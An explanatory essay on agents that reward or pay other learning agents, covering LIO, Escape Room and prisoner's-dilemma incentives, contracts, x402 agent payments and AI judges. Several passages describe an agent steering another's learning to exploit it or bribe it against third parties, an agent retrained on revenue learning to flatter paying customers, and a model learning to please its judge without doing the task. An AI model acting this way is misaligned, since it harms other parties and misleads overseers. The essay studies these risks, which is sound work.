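# Agents that reward or pay other agents: how learning can be manipulated, and what oversight would require

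## What does it mean for one learning agent to reward or pay another?

A learning agent is a computer program that changes its behaviour in response to the results it gets. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such programs most directly, an agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Its reward is a number it receives after acting, and it learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward. In most systems the reward comes from the task alone, for example from points in a game or a completed purchase. When several learning agents share an environment, their designers can let one agent add to another's reward. The recipient adjusts its policy to the combined reward, so the giver gains some control over what the recipient learns to do.

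Researchers built these arrangements mainly to get self-interested agents to cooperate, and they often work. But a payer can also use them to train a recipient to act in ways that leave it worse off even after the payments, or to pay the recipient for help against someone else.

### The Escape Room

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced a small game that shows both the problem and the remedy. In its two-player version, agents A and B start between a lever and a door. Pulling the lever costs 1. Leaving by the door earns 10, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls the lever, and walking to a shut door costs 1. Standing still costs nothing. Reduced to a single step, the rewards are these (A's first, then B's):

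| | B stands still | B pulls the lever | B goes to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stands still** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **A pulls the lever** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 10 |
| **A goes to the door** | −1, 0 | 10, −1 | −1, −1 |

Whatever the other agent does, pulling the lever earns −1 and standing still earns 0, so a self-interested agent never pulls. With nobody at the lever, the door stays shut and walking to it loses 1. Both agents therefore do best by standing still and earn nothing, although together they could earn 9 a round, or an average of 4.5 each if they took turns at the lever. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the term for any case in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good, from overfished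 lakes to congested networks.

Actual learners can do even worse than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learners, each training on its own reward, either stayed at the start or rushed to the door, and their combined reward was negative. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) explains why they rush to the door. While both agents are still trying actions at random, one occasionally finds the door open because the other has wandered to the lever, and a single gain of 10 outweighs many losses of 1. Both agents therefore learn to head for the door, which leaves neither at the lever to open it.

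If A gives B 1.1 every time B pulls the lever, B earns 0.1 for pulling, which beats standing still, and A keeps 8.9. The payment only moves reward from one agent to the other, so the total is still 9, but it makes the profitable combination of actions stable. Any price between 1 and 10 would leave both agents better off than standing still. The game doesn't determine the price within that range, and a payer that sets it alone has an incentive to keep it close to 1.

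### Reward channels, payment channels and contracts

"A gives B 1.1" can mean several things in practice, and they differ in how they act on B.

The most direct is a reward channel, which adds A's contribution to the number B trains on. In the design of Yang and colleagues, the recipient's total reward is its environmental reward (what it gets from the task) plus everything the other agents send, and it cannot turn any of this down. After each episode the recipient raises or lowers the probability of the actions it took according to the reward that followed. They work out the effect for the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Defecting is thus worth exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The change in the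 recipient's probability of cooperating is then proportional to

η_C − η_D − 1,

where η_C is the reward the giver sends for cooperation and η_D the reward it sends for defection. Cooperation grows when the first exceeds the second by more than 1, and shrinks when it falls short. The source of the reward appears nowhere in the expression. To the learning rule, 1.1 from another agent is the same as 1.1 from the task.

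The reward need not be scarce. Some designs subtract it from the giver's own return, while others let the giver draw on a separate budget. So far, these reward channels have mostly been studied in simple simulated agents. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues saw no real transfer of these methods to language-model agents.

A payment channel carries money, or some other resource that the recipient values. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) models it by defining an agent's utility as its payoff from the game, plus what it receives, minus what it pays. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1/3. If the first player defects while the second cooperates, the first gets 2 and the second 0. Suppose the first player's agent pays slightly more than 1/3 whenever the second player's agent cooperates. The second agent then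 learns to cooperate, and the first player ends with nearly 5/3 instead of 1/3, while the second ends with slightly more than 1/3. If the second player's agent instead pays the first's to cooperate, the two players have only 1 to share, and the second ends with nearly 2/3. Unlike a reward, money affects the recipient's behaviour only if the recipient's objective counts money. The recipient can also, in principle, send it back.

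Neither channel by itself obliges the payer to pay. Suppose A and B meet once, and A decides whether to pay after B has pulled the lever. A does best to take its 10 and pay nothing, and a B that can foresee this stands still. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, cite a general result to this effect: letting agents make gifts at will cannot change the equilibria of a game, meaning the combinations of behaviour from which no player gains by departing alone. (The payments that Kolumbus and colleagues study do change outcomes, in large part because the users of the agents fix a payment policy beforehand and leave it alone while the agents learn. That is already a form of commitment.)

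A contract makes payment obligatory. Christoffersen and colleagues use the same prisoner's dilemma as Yang and colleagues but add a contract under which a defector transfers 1.5 to a cooperator. This changes a lone defector's payoff from 0 to −1.5 and a lone cooperator's from −3 to −1.5. Cooperating now yields 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Signing is voluntary, but an agent that expects −2 without the contract and −1 with it is better off signing.

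Contracts of this sort specify transfers but leave agents free to choose their actions. *Get It in Writing* and *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) both prefer them to contracts that mandate behaviour, partly because a list of required actions is hard to write and enforce. A promise to act, without any transfer, would not help in the Escape Room, since no self-interested agent would agree to pull the lever for a payoff of −1. The drawback of transfer contracts is that the agent proposing one can take the entire gain by setting terms that leave everyone else exactly as well off signing as refusing.

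### How a language-model agent learns without changing its parameters

The account so far assumes that the agent updates its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its policy. Most agents built on large language models do not update their parameters after deployment. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), operators usually leave the parameters fixed because of the cost of repeated updates, and the agent accumulates experience in an external memory instead. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) formally describes this arrangement as a fixed model with a rule that updates the memory after each episode, so that the next action depends on both the memory and the prompt.

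Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show how close this can come to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their system stores each past situation together with the action taken and the return that followed. Facing a new decision, it retrieves the most similar situations and computes, for each action it has tried before, how far that action's average return lies above or below the average for all of them. It then adjusts the language model's own score for the action:

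new score = old score + β × (average return of this action − average return overall),

where β sets how strongly experience counts. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites, the share of tasks that the agent completed on its fifth and last attempt was 51.35 per cent with this memory and 36.30 per cent without any learning. No parameter changed between attempts.

An agent like this can respond to payment. In the system of Li and colleagues, a second language model reads each finished episode and assigns the rewards that go into memory, so a payment would shift the agent's later choices only if that model counted it as part of the result. Anyone who can influence what enters a fixed-parameter agent's memory therefore has something close to a reward channel, even if no one designed it as one.

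### No-regret learning

Theorists want results that hold for many learning methods, so they often assume only that an agent has *no regret*. An agent's regret is the total it would have earned by always playing the best single action, against the same moves by everyone else, minus the total it did earn. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

In the Escape Room example, suppose A offers B 1.1 for each pull and never pulls the lever itself. If B pulls in 20 of 100 rounds, it earns 20 × 0.1 = 2. Pulling every time would have earned 10, so B's regret is 8, or 0.08 a round. If B kept pulling at that rate forever, its average regret would stay at 0.08, which the definition of no-regret learning rules out. A no-regret learner must therefore end up pulling in nearly every round, even though it gains only 0.1 each time. Kolumbus and colleagues' two-player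 results rely on this property and hold for any algorithm that has it.

Standing still earns 0 regardless of what anyone else does, so a no-regret learner in this game cannot average less than 0 in the long run, though it can still lose for long stretches.

### When an incentive counts as manipulation

Openly paying someone for work is not ordinarily manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover all the cases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses AI systems that influence people and names incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the dimensions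 that matter. Intent and covertness are hard to establish when both parties are programs. Asking about effects is more practical, and three effects deserve separate tests.

**Is the recipient worse off than if it had refused?** Chelărescu measures exploitation by subtracting what an agent earned, incentives included, from what it would have earned by learning independently, and counts any positive difference. The result depends heavily on this baseline. In the original Escape Room, independent learners tend to rush to the shut door and lose 1 each, so an agent that pulls the lever for no pay, and also loses 1, does not count as exploited. Chelărescu therefore cut the prize at the door from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stand still and earn 0, so the same unpaid pull counts as a loss of 1. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with people, where measuring harm against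 a person's initial state fails because people change without being manipulated and many changes do them good.

**Does a third party lose?** A payment can be a bribe even when the recipient is fully informed and well paid. Kolumbus and colleagues show that when bidders in an auction pay one another, both payer and recipient can gain while the seller's revenue falls, in some auctions almost to nothing. Such a payment passes the test of the recipient's welfare but fails this one, because the seller loses. "Manipulation" is a loose term for it, since the payment manipulates the auction rather than the recipient.

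**Does it leave a false belief or a bad habit that outlasts the payment?** Suppose B chooses whichever action has the best average return in its memory. Pulling a lever costs B 1, and A pays it 2 for each of ten pulls, so B nets 1 each time. Then A stops paying. The lever's average return is still 1, while standing still returns 0, so B keeps pulling, and it takes ten unpaid pulls to bring the average down to zero. Over the twenty pulls B has earned nothing, the same as if it had refused from the start, so it passes the welfare test. But for half of that time it was working unpaid because its average was out of date. The method of Li and colleagues also averages past returns, but only over the most similar memories, so how long the habit lasts would depend on which ones it retrieves. Policy-gradient learners, which have no general guarantee against regret, can fare worse. In Chelărescu's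 modified game, one agent went on pulling the lever after its partner had stopped paying, and ended below zero.

The reverse case is just as easy to construct. If an agent accepts 1.1 for a job that turns out to cost it 3, and never takes such a job again, it is worse off than if it had refused, but it forms no lasting habit and no outsider is harmed.

The test for lasting habits is the hardest of the three to apply. Every learner needs some time to unlearn, so a little persistence proves nothing. A lasting change can also benefit the recipient, as when a temporary payment gets an agent to try a route that turns out to be better even without payment. Persistence matters when the behaviour leaves the recipient with a net loss on current terms. To identify such cases, an observer has to know those terms and what else the agent could be doing.

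## Are agents being given ways to reward or pay one another?

Developers are giving AI agents payment channels, and anyone with a web server can now charge an agent. But most of the money on the best-measured channel doesn't seem to come from agents, and very little of it can be agents paying other agents. No developer appears to have deployed an agent that can reward another agent by writing to its training signal. The closest practice is training one model on another model's judgements.

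### One x402 payment, step by step

The most widely used scheme is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code reserved since 1997 in HTTP, the protocol behind the web. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the code sat unused for more than two decades because nothing existed to carry such small payments. x402 payments are made in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, and nearly always in USDC, which is worth a dollar. The tokens move on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, usually Base, which Coinbase developed.

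Suppose an agent needs a current share price and a data service charges one cent for it. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, and Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe the same sequence:

1. The agent requests the data from the service's server, as a browser requests a page.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent to that address, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
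4. A facilitator, which is a go-between service, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The server sends the data.

The agent pays from a wallet that a developer has funded beforehand. It needs no account with the seller, and no person approves the purchase. The protocol allows but doesn't require an AI on either side, so an agent can sell through it as well as buy. Amazon's cloud service has built x402 into its tools for agents, and FintecDaily lists collaboration between agents among the things those agents can pay for.

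The main attraction is that card fees would far exceed such prices. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard American rate for online card payments of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, which is about thirty times the price of a one-cent purchase. The network fee on Base averages roughly a quarter of a cent by Ling and colleagues' main estimate, and the facilitator usually absorbs it.

### Who decides what an agent may spend

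x402 moves the money but leaves open how much an agent may spend, and on what. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses that question. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy, which the other parties to the sale can check. Google gave AP2 in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication, where, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), the major card networks now take part in a working group on payments. The card networks' own route is to give the agent a card token, a stand-in for the card number. The two approaches mix easily: OpenZeppelin describes a product that pays with a card token by default and switches to stablecoins where the merchant takes them.

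Two other schemes come from the payment company Stripe. One, which it developed with OpenAI, lets a user complete a purchase inside a conversation with an assistant. It hasn't caught on so far. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* reports that American consumers' use of OpenAI's Instant Checkout stayed low until OpenAI discontinued it. The other scheme is the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe built with the company Tempo and which is closer to x402. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that it handled about $25,000 over some 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, in spring 2026.

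Some controls are in the wallet software instead. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) describes Amazon's system, in which the developer sets a budget and an expiry time for each session, and the software checks every proposed payment against the budget before signing. In *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, CryptoSlate expects growth to come from this kind of delegation, in which a user approves a budget and a list of sellers once and the agent then makes thousands of payments.

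This is convenient for developers, but it is also their main reason for caution. Hodge points out that a person has no chance to hold or review such a purchase, and that the ledger doesn't show who is responsible for the wallet. The payments are too small to trigger alarms based on value and too numerous for alarms based on counts to be useful. The protocol also doesn't confirm that the seller delivered anything. A budget protects the wallet's owner from overspending, but it doesn't stop the agent from spending five dollars on a favour to its owner at someone else's expense instead of on data. Disguised payments are one worry, and some researchers would keep agents' economies entirely separate from the human one.

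### How much of the traffic comes from agents

On 14 October 2026 the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis published *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*. According to Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September. The cumulative total in mid-2025 had been about 1,500, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, and more than 87 per cent of the payments were for less than ten cents. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

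Chainalysis seems to have identified agents by the payment scheme they used. Grigera Naón writes that the firm centred its research on x402 because the protocol was built for commerce between agents. Roy writes in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* that, for an earlier report, the firm counted transactions by wallets that interact with x402. Neither account mentions a further test of whether an AI controlled a given wallet. This matters because an ordinary script can complete the same five steps and leave the same record.

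Hodge's report for TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm, tried to separate the two. It started from 198.9 million settlements worth about $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. It then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. About half the money, $25.62 million, survived as likely commerce. To this remainder Hodge applied two tests:

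- The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator broadcast its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied.
- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and requires the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller.

The strict test attributes 0.6 per cent of the screened money (roughly $150,000) to agents, and the permissive test attributes 7.5 per cent (roughly $1.9 million).

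The results depend heavily on the rule about varying amounts, which can err in both directions. Hodge concedes that an agent that buys the same one-cent service all day will look like a script. The rule can also mistake a script for an agent if the script buys varying quantities. The percentages are shares of money, whereas the Chainalysis headline is a number of payments, so the two reports contradict each other less than they appear to. They do conflict if one reads all 138 million x402 payments as payments by AI agents, but the Chainalysis method cannot support that reading.

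Ling and colleagues examined whether payments reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, without trying to recognise which payers were agents. They collected 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026, and traced where the paying wallets got their funds and where the receiving wallets sent theirs. By number, 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a group and never left it. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of linked wallets. Only 15 per cent went to a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify. In one group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 per cent of what it received to the wallet that had funded the 337.

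Some of this could be innocent. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents might be settling real purchases among them, so Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operators' intent. Chainalysis has treated self-payments as a sign of new users testing the system, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. But testing cannot explain most of the self-payments on Base, because three wallets made 98 per cent of them and all three stopped within the same two seconds. A more likely motive is to climb public rankings, which order services by number of transactions. Facilitators pay the fees, so inflating the count costs almost nothing. The largest sustained fall in traffic began on 1 January 2026, the day the dominant facilitator started charging per payment, though some of the busiest groups were also winding down that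 month.

Estimates of genuine trade therefore range from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments from apparently independent payers to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue, and could rise if services outside the catalogue were included. The upper figure counts every payment that was not provably fictitious. I give more weight to the lower figure, because the upper one includes all payments within a linked group if even a little money left that group.

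Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the definition. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted every transfer in August 2026 that used the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, and found that 88 per cent of the money passed through one contract for moving funds between blockchains. It then classed tiny payments as agent payments, and so attributed 71 per cent of the payments to agents. But two repeating loops accounted for 83 per cent of the payments attributed to agents. In one, a wallet on Base paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. In the other, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent circulated among a few hundred addresses on another blockchain, Polygon. Hodge's method would exclude both, the first because it was a bulk flow from one payer and the second because the price never varied.

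### Agents paying agents, or agents buying services

None of these studies tested whether the recipient of a payment was an agent, so there is no direct figure for payments between agents. Hodge's permissive test implies a rough upper limit. If agents sent at most 7.5 per cent of the screened money, they sent one another at most about $1.9 million in roughly sixteen months, unless the test missed many single-purpose agents.

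The services being bought also suggest ordinary purchases. In the Chainalysis breakdown that FintecDaily reports, the largest category is inference, meaning calls to a language model, priced by the amount of text processed. Data and search services come next, and automated code checks are a smaller category. Hodge's analysis by value shows a less clear pattern, with speculative tokens prominent in late 2025, one payment contract dominant in early 2026, and AI services returning in the middle of the year.

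An agent can pay another AI in a limited sense, by buying help from a stronger model or a code check from an automated auditor. The money goes to the company that runs the service, at a posted price, and nothing suggests that the model giving the answer learns from the sale. This differs from the Escape Room, where one agent pays another to act differently.

The pattern of payments fits the same reading. Ling and colleagues found that wallets paid their payers back hardly more often than chance would predict. Among the forty busiest recipients, the typical pair had no payers in common. They describe the network as separate stars, each with many wallets paying one centre, rather than as a marketplace. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a shop's customers don't usually sell to it, and because the artificial traffic could hide a small real market. Bitquery found a wider spread of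 buyers and sellers on the blockchain Solana, where no seller took more than 5.4 per cent of one day's tiny payments. But Ling and colleagues, who counted only payments through known facilitators, found that one recipient took 65 per cent of Solana's total over their whole period.

### Reward channels

A reward channel between agents requires more than a wallet, because the reward an agent trains on normally exists only inside a developer's training system. No deployed reward channel seems to have appeared since Hammond and colleagues' report in early 2025.

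Developers do, however, routinely use one model's judgements to set another model's reward. The model in training writes several answers to a request. A second model, the judge, scores or ranks them against written criteria, and the training algorithm makes the higher-rated answers more likely. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a version in which the model judges its own work. One copy writes the answers, and another compares them in pairs against a list of criteria. The developers keep updating the judge on tasks whose answers a program can check, so that its judgements on other tasks stay tied to objective results.

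A judge and an agent that sends rewards differ in who controls them. A developer chooses the judge's criteria, can replace the judge, and normally gives it nothing to gain from what the other model learns. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the agent that gives rewards has its own task and learns to send whatever rewards help it with that task. A judge would become this kind of agent if its developer also trained it on results that the other model's behaviour affects.

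Developers use AI judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no answer that a program can check. They are cautious mainly because a model can learn to score well with the judge without doing the task better. The case for letting agents set one another's rewards is narrower, resting mostly on the simulations in which such rewards turned mutual loss into cooperation. Developers who want two language-model agents to cooperate can often just instruct them to. A company that let an outside agent influence its training signal would also give up some control over what its model learns.

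A payment channel can also unintentionally become a reward channel. Suppose a developer runs an agent that sells research summaries through x402, and retrains it each week to increase its revenue. Every customer's payment is then part of the reward. A customer who pays one cent for a balanced summary and ten for a flattering one is training the agent to flatter, and needs no access to the developer's systems beyond the ability to buy. An agent with fixed parameters would also shift toward flattery if its memory recorded which summaries had earned the most.

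## How can an agent learn what reward to give?

The simplest way to build an agent that rewards others is to add "give a reward" to its actions and let ordinary reinforcement learning work out when to use it. This seldom works well, because the benefit of a gift comes too late. Suppose A gives B 1.1 for pulling the lever in the Escape Room. B has already pulled it, so the gift can only change B's behaviour in later episodes, after B has updated its policy, often many times. An ordinary learner judges an action by the rewards that follow it within the same episode. Within that episode, the gift only lowers A's reward, so A tends to learn not to give.

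Yang and colleagues dealt with the delay by giving the payer a model of how the recipient learns. In their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the payer works out how a slightly different reward would have changed the recipient's latest update, and how that change would have affected the payer's own task.

### How LIO works

A LIO agent has a policy that chooses its ordinary actions and a separate incentive function that rewards other agents. The incentive function is a small neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just done, and outputs a reward for each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. With one agent giving rewards and one receiving them, a round of training goes as follows.

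The agents play an episode. At each step t, the recipient's total reward is

r_t = r_t^env + r_η(o_t, a_t),

where r_t^env is its environmental reward, a_t is the action it took, o_t is what the payer observed, and r_η is the payer's incentive function, with adjustable parameters η.

The recipient then changes the parameters of its policy π from θ to θ′:

θ′ = θ + β Σ_t G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t).

Here ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a_t more likely in the situation where the recipient took it. G_t is the total reward, including incentives, that the recipient collected from step t onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step of delay after t. The learning rate β sets the size of the change. This is the standard policy-gradient rule, and the payer's incentives enter it only through G_t.

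Next the agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies, which gives the payer a measurement of what its incentives achieved. The payer adjusts η to increase

J(η) = V − αL(η).

V is the payer's expected discounted environmental reward under the updated policies, which the payer estimates from the new episode. L(η) = Σ_t γ^t |r_η(o_t, a_t)| is the discounted sum of the rewards it gave in the earlier episode, and α is the weight on this penalty. J excludes rewards the payer received from others because its policy already learns from them.

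The payer's task reward contains no η, so the incentives can affect V only by changing θ′. The chain rule of calculus turns this into a product:

dV/dη = (dθ′/dη) × (dV/dθ′).

The term dθ′/dη is how much the recipient's new parameters would change if the incentives changed slightly. The payer obtains it by differentiating the recipient's update rule, which gives β Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t) × dG_t/dη. The term dV/dθ′ is how much the payer's own reward depends on the recipient's policy. The payer estimates it from the fresh episode using the usual policy-gradient formula, with its own later rewards in place of the recipient's. If the payer did well after the recipient pulled the lever, the product of the two terms shifts the incentives to make pulling more likely. With several recipients, the payer computes this product for each and adds them up.

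When Yang and colleagues used the same episode for both updates instead of generating a fresh one, results varied more between runs and the payer gave more reward than it needed to.

### The prisoner's dilemma by hand

Take the same prisoner's dilemma as before, and suppose the payer offers 1.5 for cooperation and nothing for defection. The recipient's rewards are then:

| | Recipient cooperates | Recipient defects |
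|---|---|---|
| **Payer cooperates** | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| **Payer defects** | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | −2 |

The incentive outweighs the 1 that the recipient would otherwise gain by defecting, so cooperating is now worth 0.5 more in either row.

A LIO payer finds its way there by small steps. Let p be the recipient's probability of cooperating, and k a step size that absorbs the learning rate and the discounting. With η_C and η_D again as the incentives for cooperation and defection, the recipient's update is

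p′ = p + k(η_C − η_D − 1).

With p = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.4 if the payer offers nothing and rises to 0.55 if it offers 1.5 for cooperation. The payer gains 2 whenever the recipient cooperates instead of defecting. It gets −1 rather than −3 if the payer itself cooperates, and 0 rather than −2 if the payer defects. So raising η_C by one unit raises p′ by k, which is worth 2k, or 0.2, to the payer in each round. Raising η_D by one unit loses the payer the same amount.

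These values don't depend on p or on the current size of the incentives, so every update raises η_C and lowers η_D until the difference passes 1 and the recipient turns towards cooperation. When both agents are payers, each draws the other into cooperating, and Yang and colleagues proved that the exact version of their method always ends in mutual cooperation. Their proof assumes that giving incentives costs the payer nothing, and this assumption matters a good deal.

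### The experiments of 2020

Yang and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma and the Escape Room 20 times each. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents came close to the best possible joint reward of −2. In the Escape Room, two agents came close to the best possible total of 9. With three agents, two have to pull the lever for the third to leave, and they came close to the best possible total of 8. Agents that ended up at the lever received incentives for pulling it and almost none for anything else, while the agent that left by the door eventually received almost no incentives.

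The comparison with simpler agents that give rewards supports the argument about delay. The researchers gave ordinary policy-gradient learners an extra action that sent a fixed reward of 2, 1.5 or 1.1, or let them choose any amount up to a maximum. These agents sometimes solved the Escape Room, but their results varied widely from run to run. LOLA's results also varied widely. In this earlier method, an agent anticipates its partner's next learning step but tries to influence it only through its own actions, which in this test included giving a reward. LOLA, without being able to give rewards, had done about as well as LIO in the prisoner's dilemma, so LIO's advantage was in the Escape Room, where the two roles differ.

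In Cleanup, the hardest test, agents earn 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning earns nothing. Over five runs on each of two map sizes, LIO agents collected far more apples than ordinary learners, with or without a "give reward" action, and far more than agents whose built-in rewards penalised inequality. They approached the score of a central learner that controlled both agents and maximised their joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

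Yang and colleagues also tested one agent's incentive function at intervals against scripted partners. Midway through training, it gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too. They suggest that the agent had forgotten the difference because its real partner had stopped missing. So the incentive function was accurate only for behaviour that the agent still encountered in training.

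These experiments show that a self-interested agent can learn which behaviour to reward without anyone writing the reward rule for it. However, the games were small and had few agents, and there were only five runs of Cleanup.

### When the payer really pays

The cost αL(η) is only a penalty in the payer's calculation. It is not deducted from the payer's own reward, as *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also points out. Yang and colleagues set α to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, where a reward worth 1 to the recipient counted as only 0.0001 against the payer. They set α highest in the Escape Room, at 1, though the payer learned from the cost at only a tenth of the rate at which it learned from the benefits. They found that α had to be chosen carefully. If it is too high, incentives shrink to nothing before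 either agent has learned what effect they have, and if it is zero, the payer may give large rewards that achieve nothing.

Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, worked out what happens when every reward is deducted from the payer's own. They object that free incentives create value from nothing and can exceed the benefit they bring. In the example above, the recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the payer, but the maximum incentive is 3.

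With real payment, an incentive for cooperation has a cost as well as a benefit. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the update rule of Sun and colleagues changes η_C in proportion to

2k − p′.

The 2k term is the gain described earlier, which arises because one more unit of incentive makes the recipient cooperate slightly more often after its next update. The p′ term is what the payer loses by offering that extra unit, since it hands the unit over every time the recipient cooperates. If the recipient learns slowly, with k = 0.1, the payer raises its offer only while the recipient cooperates less than 20 per cent of the time, and lowers it above that. The payer therefore withdraws the incentive just as it begins to work, and the recipient drifts back towards defection.

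Their theorem makes this exact for two agents that start out identical. Lasting cooperation is certain if 2k is at least 1, and otherwise the probability of cooperating never settles at 1. With γ at 0.99, the recipient's learning rate has to be at least 0.005 to guarantee lasting cooperation. Even this condition is somewhat optimistic, because the update rule leaves out part of the payer's expense. A higher offer also brings more cooperation, which the payer has to pay for too.

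An incentive of 1.1 that secures a benefit of 2 is worth giving for as long as the game lasts. But this payer looks only one update ahead, and a slow recipient has hardly changed by then. Yang and colleagues listed the same weakness among their open problems, and suggested that a payer might differentiate through a series of the recipient's updates.

### Gifts without conditions

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) tested the simple approach that LIO was meant to improve on, in which agents have an extra action that sends an unconditional reward and do not model the recipient. They put ten agents in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back more slowly where few remain and not at all where none do. An agent could fire one beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, or a second that split a reward of 1 among everyone in range. The agents could not tell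 one another apart, so they could not single out a considerate neighbour to reward.

The effect of the gifts depended on their source. Some agents gave from a fixed budget of 40 per episode, and others from a budget that grew by 1 for every two apples they collected. Both groups depleted the apples from about episode 1,500 to 3,500, just as agents without gifts did. Agents that lost whatever they gave away had only a brief dip in performance, and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

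Agents rewarding one another for holding back can explain at most part of the result. Early in training the agents often acted at random, and a random gift reduced the giver's reward by 1 whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned to shoot their neighbours to avoid these involuntary gifts. They were then already good at shooting when the apples ran short and removing competitors became useful. There was also some sign of restraint. When the researchers switched off both beams in the trained agents, those whose gifts had come out of their own reward were slower to become greedy. But gifting died out under all three funding rules, and every group ended with about the same performance.

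Gifts help more when cooperation is risky than when it means giving up reward. In Stag Hunt, two agents do best by hunting together, but an agent that hunts alone suffers a heavy penalty, so learners often settle for foraging. According to *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), a gift during training can reduce the recipient's risk and encourage it to try hunting. Once both agents hunt, neither has a reason to stop, and the gifts are no longer needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator has a reason to defect again as soon as the gifts end.

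### Contracts that agents learn to propose

Another way to deal with the delay is to use a binding contract. If agents have already learned to act under many different contracts, the proposer can observe the effect of its offer in the same episode.

Christoffersen and colleagues turned this into a training procedure with two phases. In the first, the researchers impose random contracts, and the agents learn how to behave under each contract and what it is worth to them. In the second, the researchers freeze that behaviour, and the agents learn only which contracts to propose and accept. One agent proposes a contract, and if any other agent vetoes it, they all play the original game.

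They also proved that, if all agents can observe the whole game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome has the highest possible total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by departing from its plan at any stage, which rules out empty threats. The total is highest because the other agents accept a contract only if they do at least as well as they would without one, and the proposer keeps everything above that. The proposer therefore gains most by proposing the contract that maximizes the total.

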